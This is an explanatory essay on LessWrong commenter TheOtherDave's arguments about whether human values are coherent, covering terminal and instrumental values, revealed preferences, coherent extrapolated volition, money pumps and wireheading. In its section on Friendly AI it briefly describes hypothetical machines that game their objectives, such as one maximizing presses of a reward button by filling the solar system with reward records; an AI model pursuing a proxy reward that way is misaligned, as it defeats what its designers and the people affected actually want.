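# TheOtherDave's LessWrong comments on human values and preferences

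## TheOtherDave and the LessWrong debate about human values

TheOtherDave is the username of a commenter on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that grew up around the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The user's profile lists 6,916 comments and two posts. Most comments date from the early 2010s, and the newest is from May 2017. Many of the comments discuss what human values are, whether they are compatible with one another, and what a powerful machine would have to know about them to serve people well.

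Almost all of TheOtherDave's karma, the running total of votes from other users, comes from replying to other people. LessWrong's ranking in June 2026, nine years after the last comment, put TheOtherDave in 31st place with 22,657 points. TheOtherDave's two posts scored 44 and 12, so comments must account for nearly all the rest, at roughly three points each. TheOtherDave was active during the forum's first heyday. A history on the EA Forum dates the start of LessWrong's decline to around 2013 and its relaunch, with new software and a full-time team, to late 2017, after TheOtherDave had stopped commenting.

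Neither post sets out a theory of values. One, *Link: Monetizing anti-akrasia mechanisms*, links to an article about a gym scheme ("akrasia" is acting against one's own better judgment). TheOtherDave (2012), in *[META] 'Rational' vs 'Optimized'*, floated replacing one of the forum's favorite words with another. An exchange in the thread below that post is fairly typical of how TheOtherDave argues. When another user suggested "decision optimization" as a name for what the forum's members practice, TheOtherDave agreed that it conveyed more than "rationality" but preferred to name the actual task, such as making more consistent probability estimates. TheOtherDave added that someone who couldn't name the task should wonder how they knew they were working on it.

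TheOtherDave's views take some piecing together because they appear in replies, which borrow the other person's terms and often their thought experiment, and may grant a premise just to see where it leads. Around 2016, another user assured TheOtherDave that wishes are safe as long as one's preferences are coherent, stable and self-consistent. TheOtherDave began the reply with "Yes, absolutely," which looks like agreement on its own, but then added that their own preferences were none of those things. That had probably been the worry in the first place, years earlier.

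### Why the forum cared what values are

LessWrong was interested in values for a practical reason, which was that a Friendly AI seemed to need a goal. Friendly AI was the forum's term in this period for a powerful AI whose actions are good for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work into three problems: keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites its own code, choosing something nice for it to do, and designing the framework for those goals so that it doesn't wipe out the human species along the way. He thought the last problem was the hardest and the second was about midway in difficulty.

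His examples of failure involve machines that do precisely what their designers specified. An AI that seeks presses of a "reward button" may fill the solar system with ever-larger records of reward, and one that learned to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. More intelligence would not help, because being better at reaching goals does not determine which goals an AI has. TheOtherDave made the same point in the 2012 thread about words, writing that a sufficiently general optimizer can serve a huge range of values, most of which "aren't mine" and many of which are opposed to TheOtherDave's.

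Yudkowsky thought a short list of moral rules was no better. He pictured human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components, U1, U2, U3 and so on. If a programmer copied only the first ten into a machine, it would completely disregard the rest. It might, for instance, keep people from harm even if that meant taking away their liberty. He added that this picture was a simplification, because human psychology does not really run on utility functions. Forum members debated the question despite his warning that this was the part of the problem people most enjoy arguing about, and that their conclusions would make no difference without a technical solution.

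### Means and ends

Much of the vocabulary for that argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because it leads to something else they want.

Yudkowsky's opening example is a person who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile's drive away has some. Driving there requires getting into the car, which requires opening the door, which requires the keys, so the person puts the keys in a pocket. The person then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the store, takes the keys back out, and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

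Nobody finds this difficult in practice. What struck Yudkowsky was how easily people lose the distinction once they discuss "goals" in the abstract, and he put part of the blame on English, which has one word, "want", for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. So he turned to a formula. A simple decision-maker has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It also has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, and an estimate of how likely each outcome is given each action. The expected utility of an action A is then

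EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

where the sum runs over all outcomes O. For each outcome, multiply its utility by its probability given the action, then add up the results. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's own numbers, a sister with pneumonia has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and she gets the penicillin.

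The chocolate case works the same way. In this example, getting chocolate has utility 1 and not getting it has utility 0. The following chances are invented for illustration.

| Action | Chance of chocolate before the earthquake | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the supermarket | 0.9 | 0 |
| Order a chocolate pizza | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Before the earthquake, the drive has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, which beats the pizza. Afterwards it has 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so driving is no better than sitting on the sofa, and worse if fuel costs anything. The person still likes chocolate exactly as much as before. The drive lost all its value only because their belief about the supermarket changed.

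Yudkowsky's main point about instrumental values is that they depend on beliefs. Someone who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting it for their sister without loving her any less. Some political quarrels work the same way. Two people who both want less crime can disagree about gun bans because they disagree about what gun bans do, and each may wrongly think the other is a monster. Other quarrels are about terminal values themselves, and new facts may not settle them.

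The formula contains no instrumental values, because its actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear when a planner notices that some intermediate state, such as being in the car, usually leads to what they want, and starts planning for that state first. This saves effort, but it is only a shortcut, and someone who wants to get into a car still wouldn't tear the door off with a steam shovel. The formula also fixes a problem with the plain-English definition. A person might refuse to save their sister if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so they seem to value her life only conditionally. The formula treats "sister lives, Earth destroyed" as a single outcome with very low utility.

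Yudkowsky used the same framework to argue against the claim that everyone is selfish at bottom, which implies that a mother helps her son for the sake of her own happiness. Some mothers die pushing a son out of the path of a truck, and they cannot expect to be happy afterwards. The defender of selfishness replies that such a mother must have attached more importance to that choice. Yudkowsky called this a type error, the programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. Her ranking of the action is a matter of expected utility, which actions have. Her goal is a matter of utility, which outcomes have, and the outcome she wanted was a living son. The difference bears on wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward directly in the brain instead of through its normal causes. If people valued only their own states of mind, they would lose nothing by wireheading. But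 a mother who wants her son alive loses a great deal if she gets only the pleasant belief that he is.

Terminal values are still hard to find. The formula sketches an ideal decider, but Yudkowsky thought the human brain jumbles means and ends together, so that people can discover their own values only through error-prone "cognitive archaeology". For example, reducing crime can feel like an end in itself until someone asks what is bad about crime. *Terminal Value*, a March 2014 wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, acknowledged that nobody knew how far the concept applies to living things. TheOtherDave came to suspect that the whole distinction between means and ends is misleading.

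### What people say, what they choose, and what fits together

The other terms come mostly from economics and philosophy. A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the revealed preference approach as inferring preferences from observed choices, such as a consumer's choice of one bundle of goods when they could also have afforded another. Researchers who collect stated preferences ask about hypothetical choices. Some of them have long worried about relying on hypothetical choices, according to *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, but there may be no other data for a product that does not exist yet.

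The gym scheme in TheOtherDave's *Link* post shows how what people say they want can differ from what their choices suggest. Its members agreed in advance to pay a penalty whenever they missed a planned workout. They say they want to exercise, but when they skip a workout, their behavior suggests they want to stay at home. Signing up was also a choice, and it suggests they want to exercise, so even someone who infers preferences only from choices has to decide which choices count.

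Preferences are coherent if they rank outcomes without contradiction. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has incoherent preferences. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher one than juice, and juice a higher one than tea. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and judgments no longer conflict after repeated revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the adjustment as mutual, with people sometimes revising a principle to fit a firm judgment about a case and sometimes revising the judgment.

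### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the target for an AI, meaning that it should act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected further. He introduced "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In Yudkowsky's view, giving Fred box A because he asked for it does not help him.

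The better-informed Fred in this example differs very little from the real one. CEV extrapolates much further, to what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also sincerely wants to become a person who does not hate. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. CEV includes the condition about growing up together because people form their views in company, so an AI would be wrong to predict what each person would conclude alone in a padded cell. The procedure somewhat resembles a search for reflective equilibrium, except that a machine forecasts the revisions instead of waiting for people to make them.

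Yudkowsky named three ways the forecast can go bad. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred's future wishes depend on decisions he has not made yet. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as rejecting a banana if he got one and complaining if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. It is short if he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, and long if he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

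The word "coherent" in CEV describes agreement between people rather than coherent preferences. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement opposing them. It increases as more people agree and as they care more or have more settled views, and it decreases as more people object.

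When people's wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky gave no formula for trading numbers against strength, but he thought blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and preventing something should take less consensus than steering humanity toward one particular future. He imagined an 80 percent chance that our far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole forecast turned out too chaotic, a young Friendly AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or else shut down safely, rather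 than guess.

He partly withdrew these rules before finishing the document. Two days after writing them, he decided that they might make the system too hard to change, because people would need near-unanimous agreement to replace a bad starting procedure with a better one. He now wanted a sufficiently strong majority of wishes to be able to rewrite the procedure, and he treated the rules on conflict as features that a good future might or might not have. CEV became a first step, a way to ask humanity what arrangement it would want, which might not be CEV. He added that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005. LessWrong's users were still arguing about it years later, including about whether anyone could carry it out.

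Any such scheme relies on assumptions about what there is in people to extrapolate, and TheOtherDave often returns to four questions about them. Do a person's values form a coherent system, or do they only seem to when no one looks closely? How do values relate to what people say and what they choose? How do values change, and when is a change an improvement by the person's own standards? What would it mean to satisfy people's values, particularly if this were done by a machine that understands people better than they understand themselves?

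## Whether human values form a coherent system

In December 2010, someone, probably TheOtherDave, suggested in a long comment on LessWrong's monthly open thread that the line between terminal and instrumental values "may be a misleading distinction". The commenter mentions a husband, as TheOtherDave did elsewhere, and hedges in much the same way, but this isn't proof. They wrote the comment mostly to clear up their own confusions and offered to finish it and post it properly if a few people found it interesting, but neither of TheOtherDave's two posts is that essay.

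### A network with nothing at the bottom

The comment starts from the chocolate example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. TheOtherDave accepted that driving to get chocolate is only a means to having it. But the example leaves out the other things that wanting chocolate depends on, which makes chocolate look like a fixed point on which everything else rests. TheOtherDave thought this encouraged readers to expect that real people have such fixed points, and that clever enough philosophers could find them.

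The alternative goes roughly like this:

1. People's values support one another in a network.
2. A network need not have a root, meaning a value that supports others and needs no support itself.
3. So the values that look terminal may be instrumental values at the edge of whatever part of the network someone has examined so far.
4. In that case there may be no shared terminal value underneath to settle the conflicts among the rest, and even our distant descendants could have goals that block one another.
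5. So "maybe humanity's values simply aren't coherent".

TheOtherDave took Yudkowsky's essays on ethics to mean that people who share terminal values can compromise about means, but beings with different terminal values have no basis for compromise. Since instrumental values are plainly neither stable nor shared, the hope of finding one set of goals for a Friendly AI to serve depended on terminal values being both stable and shared, even after changes as drastic as immortality.

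### Wanting to marry someone who doesn't want to marry

TheOtherDave's own example is a hypothetical person who wants to marry their boyfriend and also wants him to be happy. If marriage would make the boyfriend happy, the first wish serves the second, much as driving serves the desire for chocolate. If marriage would make no difference to his happiness, the person still wants both things. They also still want both if the boyfriend doesn't want to get married and marrying would make him less happy, but then they can't have both.

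According to TheOtherDave, the conflict could be resolved if both wishes serve a deeper goal that nobody has discovered yet. Otherwise, the couple must find a compromise that leaves at least one wish partly unsatisfied.

A single utility function can rank the compromise highest without any deeper goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person gives the wish to marry a weight of 4 and the boyfriend's happiness a weight of 6, and that the couple could also throw a big party for their relationship without marrying.

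| What the couple does | Wish to marry | Wish for his happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marry | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Carry on as they are | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Throw the party | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The party wins, even though it doesn't fully satisfy either wish. If the wish to marry had a weight of 12, and the party still satisfied half of it, marrying would win by 12 to 11. The person has an answer in both cases, but the two wishes remain just as opposed.

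The marriage example is awkward for the network argument, though. The drive to the store counts as instrumental because it becomes pointless if it no longer leads to chocolate. In the marriage example, the person would keep both wishes even if the link between them were cut, which suggests that they want each at least partly for its own sake. The network would then have two roots instead of none. TheOtherDave could answer that cutting one link leaves others in place. The person might also want to marry for hospital visiting rights, or to please their mother. Cutting the link would then show only that the wish to marry does not rest entirely on the boyfriend's happiness.

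A network with no roots at all is stranger than it sounds. If a person has finitely many values, and wants each of them only because of another, then following the reasons must eventually lead back to a value already on the list. Suppose someone wants money only because it brings status 90 percent of the time, and wants status only because it brings money 90 percent of the time. Writing M and S for what money and status are worth to them,

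M = 0.9 × S and S = 0.9 × M, so M = 0.81 × M

which is true only if M is 0. Neither is worth anything. If the links were certain, M would equal S and any number would do, so the equations would not determine whether the person cared about either. Now let the person enjoy status a little for its own sake, with a value of 1. Then S = 1 + 0.9 × M, which gives status a value of about 5.3 and money about 4.7. But status is now partly a terminal value. On Yudkowsky's definitions, then, a network needs at least one terminal value somewhere or nothing in it is worth wanting.

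A later writer on the forum compared values to genes to describe a kind of network that avoids this problem. Some genes evolved early, and later ones had to be compatible with them, so replacing an early gene now would break too much. Similarly, people start with some values and develop strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become values too and lead to further strategies. On this account, a value that looks terminal is one that is hard to replace because so many other values and strategies depend on it. This is a plausible account of how people acquire their values, but it leaves open whether those values form a coherent system.

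### One ranking of possible worlds

About three years after the comment, another user wrote that they didn't see how it counted against terminal values. In this user's picture, a person lists the universes their actions could lead to and chooses the one they like best. The terminal value lies in the choice of universe, and the steps toward it are instrumental. Having several terminal values is no problem, because the person can combine them into one goal, "Fulfill my preferences", and balance them against each other, as in the table above. The user admitted that living things don't really have preferences this neat.

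TheOtherDave agreed that preferences could be a way of sorting universes, that "values", "preferences" and "goals" were more or less interchangeable words, and that a person could in principle weigh conflicting goals and combine them. This concedes a lot, because someone who can sort every possible universe from best to worst has coherent preferences. However tangled the links between their wishes, the ranking already takes those links into account. TheOtherDave's main reservation was that the sorting might be too complicated for a real mind, which might still need to keep track of which wishes support which.

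TheOtherDave remained suspicious of how people use the word "terminal", thinking that they often mistake a means for an end because they haven't thought enough about what it is for. So in practice TheOtherDave took "terminal values" to mean "instrumental values I haven't yet thought enough about to understand in detail".

This suspicion seems sensible as a habit of mind, but it is hard to disprove as a theory. If someone finds a further reason for a supposed end, the suspicion seems justified, and if they don't, TheOtherDave can reply that they haven't thought for long enough. Yet someone in severe pain probably wouldn't find a further reason for wanting it to stop, even if they thought about it for longer.

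Some of the trouble may come from expecting too much of terminal values. In another thread, one user argued that if human values aren't coherent or stable, there are no terminal values in any useful sense, just as anarchies have no leaders. The reply was that "terminal" doesn't mean "most important". Someone can like the smell of rain for its own sake and still give it up for almost anything else.

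### Conflict, contradiction and disagreement

The December 2010 comment moves between three ways that values can fail to fit together. One person's wishes can conflict, as in the marriage example. One person's preferences can contradict each other, so that no ranking fits them. Or two people can each have a consistent ranking but disagree with each other.

Suppose someone in Oregon is choosing between vacations in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They care about museums, warm weather and a short journey, and they rank the cities as follows.

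| What they care about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | New York | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Warm weather | Los Angeles | New York | San Francisco |
| Short journey | San Francisco | Los Angeles | New York |

So far this person's concerns only conflict, and weighting them would resolve the conflict, as it did for the wedding. But suppose this person compares cities two at a time and prefers whichever is better on two of the three counts. New York beats San Francisco on museums and weather. San Francisco beats Los Angeles on museums and the journey. Los Angeles beats New York on weather and the journey. These preferences are circular, like the ones about tea, coffee and juice, so no utility function can represent them. The contradiction comes from the rule for combining the concerns, since a weighted sum of the same concerns would give a consistent ranking.

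If each row of the table belongs to a different person, all three people have coherent preferences, but their majority votes go around in the same circle. The user who replied to TheOtherDave recommended reading about Arrow's impossibility theorem, a more general result. According to the theorem, when there are three or more options, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once, including respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. The user also wondered what happens if one thinks of a single human as several agents. One possible answer is that the person's preferences go in a circle, as those of the vacationer in Oregon do. TheOtherDave agreed that the theorem was relevant.

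The argument in the comment shows that one person's wishes can conflict, which few people would deny, but it does not establish a contradiction. Two things a person values can each lead to the other without making that person's preferences circular. For example, exercise improves health and good health makes exercise easier, but someone who values both can still rank outcomes without any cycle.

The comment ends by discussing disagreement between people, and its argument is weakest here. Without a shared terminal value, nothing guarantees that people will agree, but that is not evidence that they won't. Two people with similar rootless networks could agree about everything. Roots would not guarantee agreement either, since two people who each want, for its own sake, to be sole ruler of the world have very clear terminal values that cannot both be satisfied. Agreement depends far more on how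 similar people's networks are than on whether the networks have roots.

The comment works better as a challenge to anyone who assumed that humans share values. The user who replied thought nobody had assumed this. TheOtherDave wasn't sure, and recalled that much of what Yudkowsky had written about CEV and about life in a good future "sounded an awful lot like precisely this claim", but no longer remembered the details. CEV at least includes a search for agreement and a plan in case none is found.

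TheOtherDave spoke most clearly about contradiction within one person around 2016, admitting to preferences that were not coherent, stable or self-consistent. The admission appears in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's essay about a machine that grants wishes too literally. TheOtherDave gave no example there, and stability is a separate matter, since a person's preferences can be consistent on any given day and still change over the years. The admission is compatible with TheOtherDave's earlier concession, because a person can accept that preferences could in principle sort all the universes and still doubt that their own do.

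### Beings who want other things

TheOtherDave asked what people should do if humanity's values really don't cohere and they split into separate tribes, and suggested that they and their AIs might need "a pluralist metaethic". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. TheOtherDave wanted a version that gives moral weight to the preferences of beings with other values. These included other tribes of future humans and aliens from Yudkowsky's fiction, such as a species that kills its own children and another that cares about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. TheOtherDave read Yudkowsky's stories as presenting compromise with such creatures over terminal values as a mistake. In a footnote, TheOtherDave admitted to not having a pluralist metaethic handy.

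The proposal doesn't follow from the argument before it. Learning that the neighbors have different values does not by itself give anyone a reason to respect those values, and a person whose own values were perfectly coherent might respect them anyway. In the marriage example, anyone who wants their boyfriend to be happy gives some weight to his wish not to marry, but only as long as the affection lasts. Few people feel much affection for aliens that kill children. A pluralist would have to explain why the aliens' wishes count even without that affection, and how much they count against the children's, but TheOtherDave did not attempt either explanation.

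### Whether rational agents have to be coherent

The usual argument against circular preferences is that they will cost a person money, through what philosophers call a money pump. If the vacationer in Oregon has a ticket to San Francisco and will pay $10 for any swap they prefer, they will swap it for New York, then New York for Los Angeles, then Los Angeles for San Francisco. They will then have the ticket they started with and be $30 poorer.

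For years, some writers on AI safety went further and claimed that "coherence theorems" prove any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to this kind of pointless loss. They concluded that advanced AIs would be expected-utility maximizers. Critics later objected that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences fit the expected-utility formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not show that violating the axioms leads to losses. Money-pump arguments do concern such losses, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

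Much of the dispute concerns the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone offered a choice between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't. They have no ranking of the two. Their preferences aren't contradictory, but no utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such a person might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. Critics of the axiom answer that people can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

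One reply is that the rule works reliably only for someone who knows in advance which trades are coming. In real life, a person who has turned down two good options may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them, and then can't follow the rule. An agent with coherent preferences gets the same protection without needing the rule. On this view, training AIs to solve problems efficiently will tend to make them coherent in practice, regardless of what the theorems prove.

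TheOtherDave accepted completeness by conceding that preferences sort all possible universes. But the person who wants to marry an unwilling boyfriend may just be torn, with no weights like the 4 and the 6 in the table.

An observer also cannot settle the matter by watching what someone does. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that an observer may be able to explain a sequence of behavior as coherent even when it isn't. Coherence arguments apply to behavior together with the preferences and beliefs behind it. Someone who pays for three ticket swaps and ends up with their original ticket may have circular preferences, or they may just enjoy swapping tickets.

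## How values relate to words, choices and changes of mind

In 2012 several LessWrong users, including TheOtherDave, argued about a half-remembered version of Yudkowsky's story of Fred and the two boxes. In their version, a person wants a blue box because they believe it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in a red one. The user who brought up the story asked which box would make the person happy, and whether giving them the red one would count as making them suffer.

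### The blue box and the diamond

TheOtherDave's opponent thought an AI should serve the values people actually have, not the ones they would have after a great deal of reflection. The opponent first suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could get around the problem by painting a third box blue, putting a diamond in it and handing it over. Then they objected to the example itself, saying that nobody values a blue box for its own sake and that the person actually values the diamond they think is inside.

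TheOtherDave replied that on this account the person doesn't value the diamond either, but perhaps the wealth it would bring, the things that wealth could buy, or something else. It becomes hard to name anything people value once we stop counting "the things we actually observe people trading other things for". The user who had introduced the boxes added that people may not know which of their values are terminal. Maybe they have never heard of the diamond, and like blue boxes because their ancestors could always swap one for food at a jeweler's. The opponent then conceded that this user was right ("and so is TheOtherDave").

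This weakened the opponent's position, because to decide that the person values the diamond and not the box, someone has to ask what the person would choose if they knew what was in the boxes, and that is already a small extrapolation. The opponent then argued that if the blue box contains a violent death, the person has two actual values in conflict, wanting the box and wanting not to die. That description avoids the word "extrapolated", but an AI would still have to work out which of the two wishes the person would drop on learning the facts.

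The questions need not go on forever. If the person switches to the red box when told where the diamond is, they wanted the first box only for the diamond. If they lose interest in the diamond when they get it on condition that they never sell it, they wanted it for the money. At some point, removing the next thing in the chain may make no difference to what they want. LessWrong's entry on *terminal vs instrumental* values gives enjoying chocolate as an example of such an endpoint, because the preference doesn't depend on what the person expects the chocolate to lead to. The entry adds the condition that the person approves of this enjoyment, so the case is less clear for someone who loves chocolate but wishes they didn't.

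So the regress can stop, and the money and status equations suggest that it has to stop somewhere. TheOtherDave's reply is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to find the stopping place by observation, because each test depends on what a person would do in a situation they may never face.

TheOtherDave accepted some discounting of this kind. In another thread, someone who was probably TheOtherDave found it "goofy" to conclude that Alice values drinking poison when she drinks it because she thinks it is medicine. This resembles the opponent's treatment of the blue box. But the two comments are compatible if TheOtherDave accepted that people can be wrong about what they are getting and doubted only that there is a single thing they really wanted all along.

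### What choices leave out

Schwarz recounts an example from Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, that is similar to the blue box. Someone who prefers apples to bananas may still pick the banana if they falsely believe the apple is made of wax. Hausman concludes that people's choices depend on their beliefs about the options as well as their preferences.

Some arithmetic shows how little a single choice establishes. Let a diamond be worth *d* to someone and an empty box 0, and let *p* be the probability they give to the diamond's being in the blue box. Then

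EU(blue) = p × d and EU(red) = (1 − p) × d

If *d* is positive, they take the blue box whenever *p* is above one half. If they dread the diamond, perhaps because it is stolen and the police are on their way, *d* is negative and they take the blue box whenever *p* is below one half. An observer who sees them take the blue box can't tell whether they want the diamond and think it is in that box, or dread it and think it is in the red one. The observer needs to know where they think the diamond is to infer whether they value it.

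Hausman argues, in an essay on preferences as *subjective total comparative evaluations*, that preferring one thing to another means judging it better overall, taking into account everything that matters to the person judging. On this view, choices are evidence of preferences but aren't the preferences themselves. Erik Angner and Johanna Thoma, among others, have criticized this account. Still, it allows for the person with the boxes, who chose blue but would have judged red better if they had known.

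Economists who study savings have listed five conditions that make choices a worse guide to people's interests:

- The choice is passive, as when an employee stays in whatever pension plan the employer picked.
- The options are complex.
- The person has little experience of them.
- Somebody else is marketing one of them.
- The costs and benefits arrive at different times.

The last condition applies to the gym members who signed up for penalties and then skipped their workouts, while most of the other conditions apply to nearly everyone who has chosen a mortgage.

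These economists still study behavior, but suggest doing so more selectively, for instance by making people decide instead of leaving them with a default, or by watching what they choose after long experience. They also suggest looking at what well-informed people choose, combining many people's choices, fitting a model that allows for mistakes, and asking people what they want. Looking at informed choices is similar to what Yudkowsky did with Fred, but much more modest.

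People's choices don't reveal much about their preferences for options nobody has had. If the front row stands up at a concert, everyone behind has to stand to see, and an observer might infer that the whole audience prefers standing. Most of them might rather have everyone sit, but no one person can make that happen by sitting down, so it is easier to find out what they prefer by asking them.

### What people say

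In a thread about building a Friendly AI, TheOtherDave probably discussed checking a machine's account of human values by asking people questions. TheOtherDave expected some answers to match and others to depend on who was asked, how they were asked, and whether they had eaten lunch recently.

Another LessWrong user drew a more hopeful conclusion from such confusion, arguing that only stated preferences can be inconsistent. On this view, a preference is a ranking of possible worlds, so circular preferences like the ones about tea, coffee and juice aren't really preferences. People who feel torn about abortion, for example, have considerations for and against it, and many more that they have avoided thinking about. The user thought the balance would become clear if they worked through the rest. Similarly, someone who says that killing is never acceptable and then makes an exception for self-defense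 has corrected a hasty statement without changing their preferences.

The self-defense case is convincing, but as a general theory the argument relies heavily on its definition. Another user pointed out that it proves only that preferences must be consistent if they are well defined, and that people who often can't decide may have badly defined ones. A third user reported that, after years of reflecting on the question, they still had preferences that no utility function could represent. These violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without being circular. When this user asked how much reflection would be enough, the first user wanted to see a hard example.

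Maurice Allais, a French economist, supplied a famous one in the 1950s. It asks people to choose between A and B twice.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A the first time and B the second. Give "nothing" a utility of 0. Choosing the certain million means that

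U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m), so 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m)

and choosing B the second time means that 0.10 × U($5m) > 0.11 × U($1m). No utilities satisfy both. Some people change one of their answers when they see this, which is what the hopeful user would predict. Others understand the algebra perfectly well and stick to both answers, because they care about certainty in a way the formula leaves out. The user can always say that these people haven't thought for long enough, but then it is unclear what could ever count against the theory. It also has to posit a consistent ranking that shows up in neither what they say nor what they do.

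TheOtherDave explains why people say one thing and do another without such a ranking. In the thread about the boxes, they described "Dave" as a shifting alliance of smaller agents, with different coalitions in charge at different times. One coalition makes a commitment. A later one doesn't want to lose credibility by openly repudiating it, so it quietly fails to follow through and says that it forgot, got distracted, or suffered from akrasia. This is more a metaphor than a theory of the brain, but it fits the gym members fairly well. On this picture, if there is an answer to whether they *really* want to exercise, it may depend on which coalition is in charge at the time.

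### Correcting a belief or changing a value

The person with the boxes was wrong about where the diamond was. In a LessWrong thread on *eudaimonic utilitarianism*, a moral theory based on flourishing, one user thought they might be wrong about something much more central to their values.

This user, who cared mainly about reducing suffering, had argued that wireheading everyone would be fine in theory. They saw nothing urgently wrong with the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which keeps people content with drugs, conditioning and deliberate brain damage, as long as nobody in it wanted their experience to change. When an appalled reader asked how much brain damage would be acceptable, the user answered that any amount would be, if the conscious experience stayed the same.

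Someone who was probably TheOtherDave then asked the user why they would bother with wireheading at all. If P people each suffer S units a day, and it takes a week to wirehead them but only a day to kill them, then killing them prevents 6 × P × S more units of suffering than wireheading them. The user did not dispute this, but said they wanted to do something meaningful or altruistic for its own sake, and that they might be mistaken about what that was.

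TheOtherDave restated the position to check it, roughly as follows:

1. The user wants to do whatever is meaningful.
2. The user currently believes that the meaningful acts are exactly the acts that reduce suffering.
3. Wireheading and genocide reduce suffering.
4. So the user currently wants wireheading and genocide.

The user agreed that this was about right. If further argument persuaded them that step 2 was false, they would stop wanting both.

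Someone who wants to reduce suffering for its own sake endorses the same acts as the user today, but the two should react differently to the argument's conclusion. If the user is more certain that genocide isn't meaningful than they are of step 2, they should give up step 2. The other person doesn't rely on step 2, so they have to treat their horror at genocide as a competing value or as a feeling to overcome.

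The user also has reason to be careful in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 95 percent sure of step 2, and that killing everyone would be worth 1 if step 2 is true and −100 if it is false. The expected value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05, so they shouldn't do it. The user reasoned similarly. They had little confidence in moral views that hold more conscious life to be better, but thought far more was at stake if those views were right, and expected their support for wireheading to remain hypothetical.

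So step 4 doesn't yet follow. The belief in step 2 gives the user a reason to want genocide, but other reasons may outweigh it.

It is harder to say whether step 2 is a belief, because there may be no way to check it like opening the boxes. The user admitted that once they said exactly what they meant by "altruistic", the equation might become trivially true or false. And if "meaningful" just stands for whatever they end up endorsing, every change of mind will count as a correction, however it came about. Their main reason for seeing their past changes as corrections was that they hadn't felt like failures to preserve their goals, which was the alternative. That is weak evidence, since a gradual change of values might well feel like learning.

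*My attitude towards death* (2022) raises the same question about a change in the fear of death. If the change resembles an update about facts, many people who fear death may be making a mistake. If it is more like a shift in values, death may be very bad by some people's values and mostly fine by others'. According to the post, no clear line separates the two, but a given change could be much closer to one than the other.

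One rough test is to ask what would change the person back. Someone who switched to the red box would return to the blue one if they learned that the tip about the diamond was a lie. The user who gave up on wireheading because of an argument might return to it if they found a flaw in the argument, so their change is at least partly a correction. If nothing a person could learn would reverse the change, it looks more like a new value.

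### Projects, pleasure and peppers

Another user asked why a rational person offered a year of wireheading would choose a year's paid vacation instead. TheOtherDave gave two possible reasons. The person might use the year to earn enough for two years of wireheading later. Or they might be committed to a project, such as buying malaria nets or raising their children, and value progress on it more than their own pleasure.

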